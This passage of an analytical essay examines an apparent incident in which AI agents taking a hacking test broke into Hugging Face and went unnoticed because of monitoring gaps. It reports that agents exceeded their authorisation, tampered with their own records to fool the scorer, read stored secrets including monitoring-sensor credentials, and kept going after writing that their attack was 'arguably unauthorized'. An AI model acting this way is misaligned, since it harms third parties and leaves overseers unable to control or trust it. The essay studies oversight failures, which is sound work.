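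Hugging Face uses a language model to sort real security signals from routine noise, and it credits this system with being the first to notice the attack. But the system was slow to produce a clear warning. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later and fuller account, several tools had picked up signals during the attack, but nothing had connected them or made the alerts urgent enough. The attackers had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

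Machine-only failures appeared after the attack. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' logs, the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the company had to run a model on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for agents that had tampered with their own records, and found that it missed several, including the agent that had started the main message board. These failures made the attack harder to investigate but did not delay its discovery.

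A shared bias more plausibly explains the decision on 27 June. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, so signs of hacking had an innocent explanation that no agent had to invent. The responders may have accepted it because it sounded right, without checking whether the test required what the agents were doing.

OpenAI reported the decision but not the reasons for it, so this is a guess. The staff may have lacked the authority to stop a run, or felt the schedule pressure that the executives had described. Even if they did fall for a plausible explanation, the bias is shared only if an AI checker would have done the same. The AI reviewer's good results don't settle this, because it judged the agents' actions directly, while the responders started from a network alert. To find out, OpenAI could give the evidence from 27 June to several models and to security staff who don't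 know what happened next, and ask each whether to stop the run.

"Nobody looking" fits the missing monitor and the researchers who received no alert. In the other cases people did look, but each group saw only part of the problem and nobody combined what the groups knew. One team saw the message board in May, and the responders traced an alert to it on 27 June, yet the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know it existed. They repaired the service as they would after an ordinary break-in, which wiped the message board as a side effect, and agents had set up another within days.

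The delay therefore seems to have come more from gaps in who was looking and what they passed on than from either kind of error. OpenAI has since made changes that address those gaps. For the most serious alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the 27 June alert, the responders would have been expected to pause the run, because they had traced the alert to real activity by the agents.

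### Did the agents choose their moment?

The agents made little effort to avoid human attention. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board in less than a week, and agents had already crashed a service on 4 July. The incident therefore shows how long a conspicuous attack can go unrecognised, not how an AI would choose acts that its checkers would miss, though a careful AI could have used the same gaps.

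Some agents did try to hide what they were doing, but from a program rather than from people. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7% of the records contained alterations, all small. When agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the program that scored the test. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents had tried to mislead human reviewers.

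The agents probably focused on the scorer because it decided whether they passed, and no person was marking the test. Their behavior therefore may not show that a rogue AI would concentrate on machine judges. An AI whose plans depended on a person's approval might have put the same effort into deceiving that person.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had reached improperly. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer, so the shortcut would have passed, and many agents went on for days without improving their scores.

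This is evidence against the claim that an AI can easily predict AI checkers. The agents knew how such a scorer might reason, but they didn't know which checks OpenAI was running. Operators could benefit from that uncertainty, although here it led the agents to attack another company.

An AI that can interfere with its checkers doesn't need to predict their errors. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. The overlap between two checkers' errors doesn't measure this risk, because calculating it assumes that both checkers are still working.

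The agents' written reasoning would have been the easiest evidence for a person to judge. One agent wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized", and then carried on. Anyone who read that line would have had reason to stop the run. But the researchers had about 1,300 extremely long records, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits.

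Later models may also be harder to check in this way. In a September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that changes to GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest model, had made it harder to audit and more prone to deception. If people can no longer rely on what a model writes as it works, they will have to judge it by its actions. Actions were most of the evidence the responders had when they let the run continue on 27 June.
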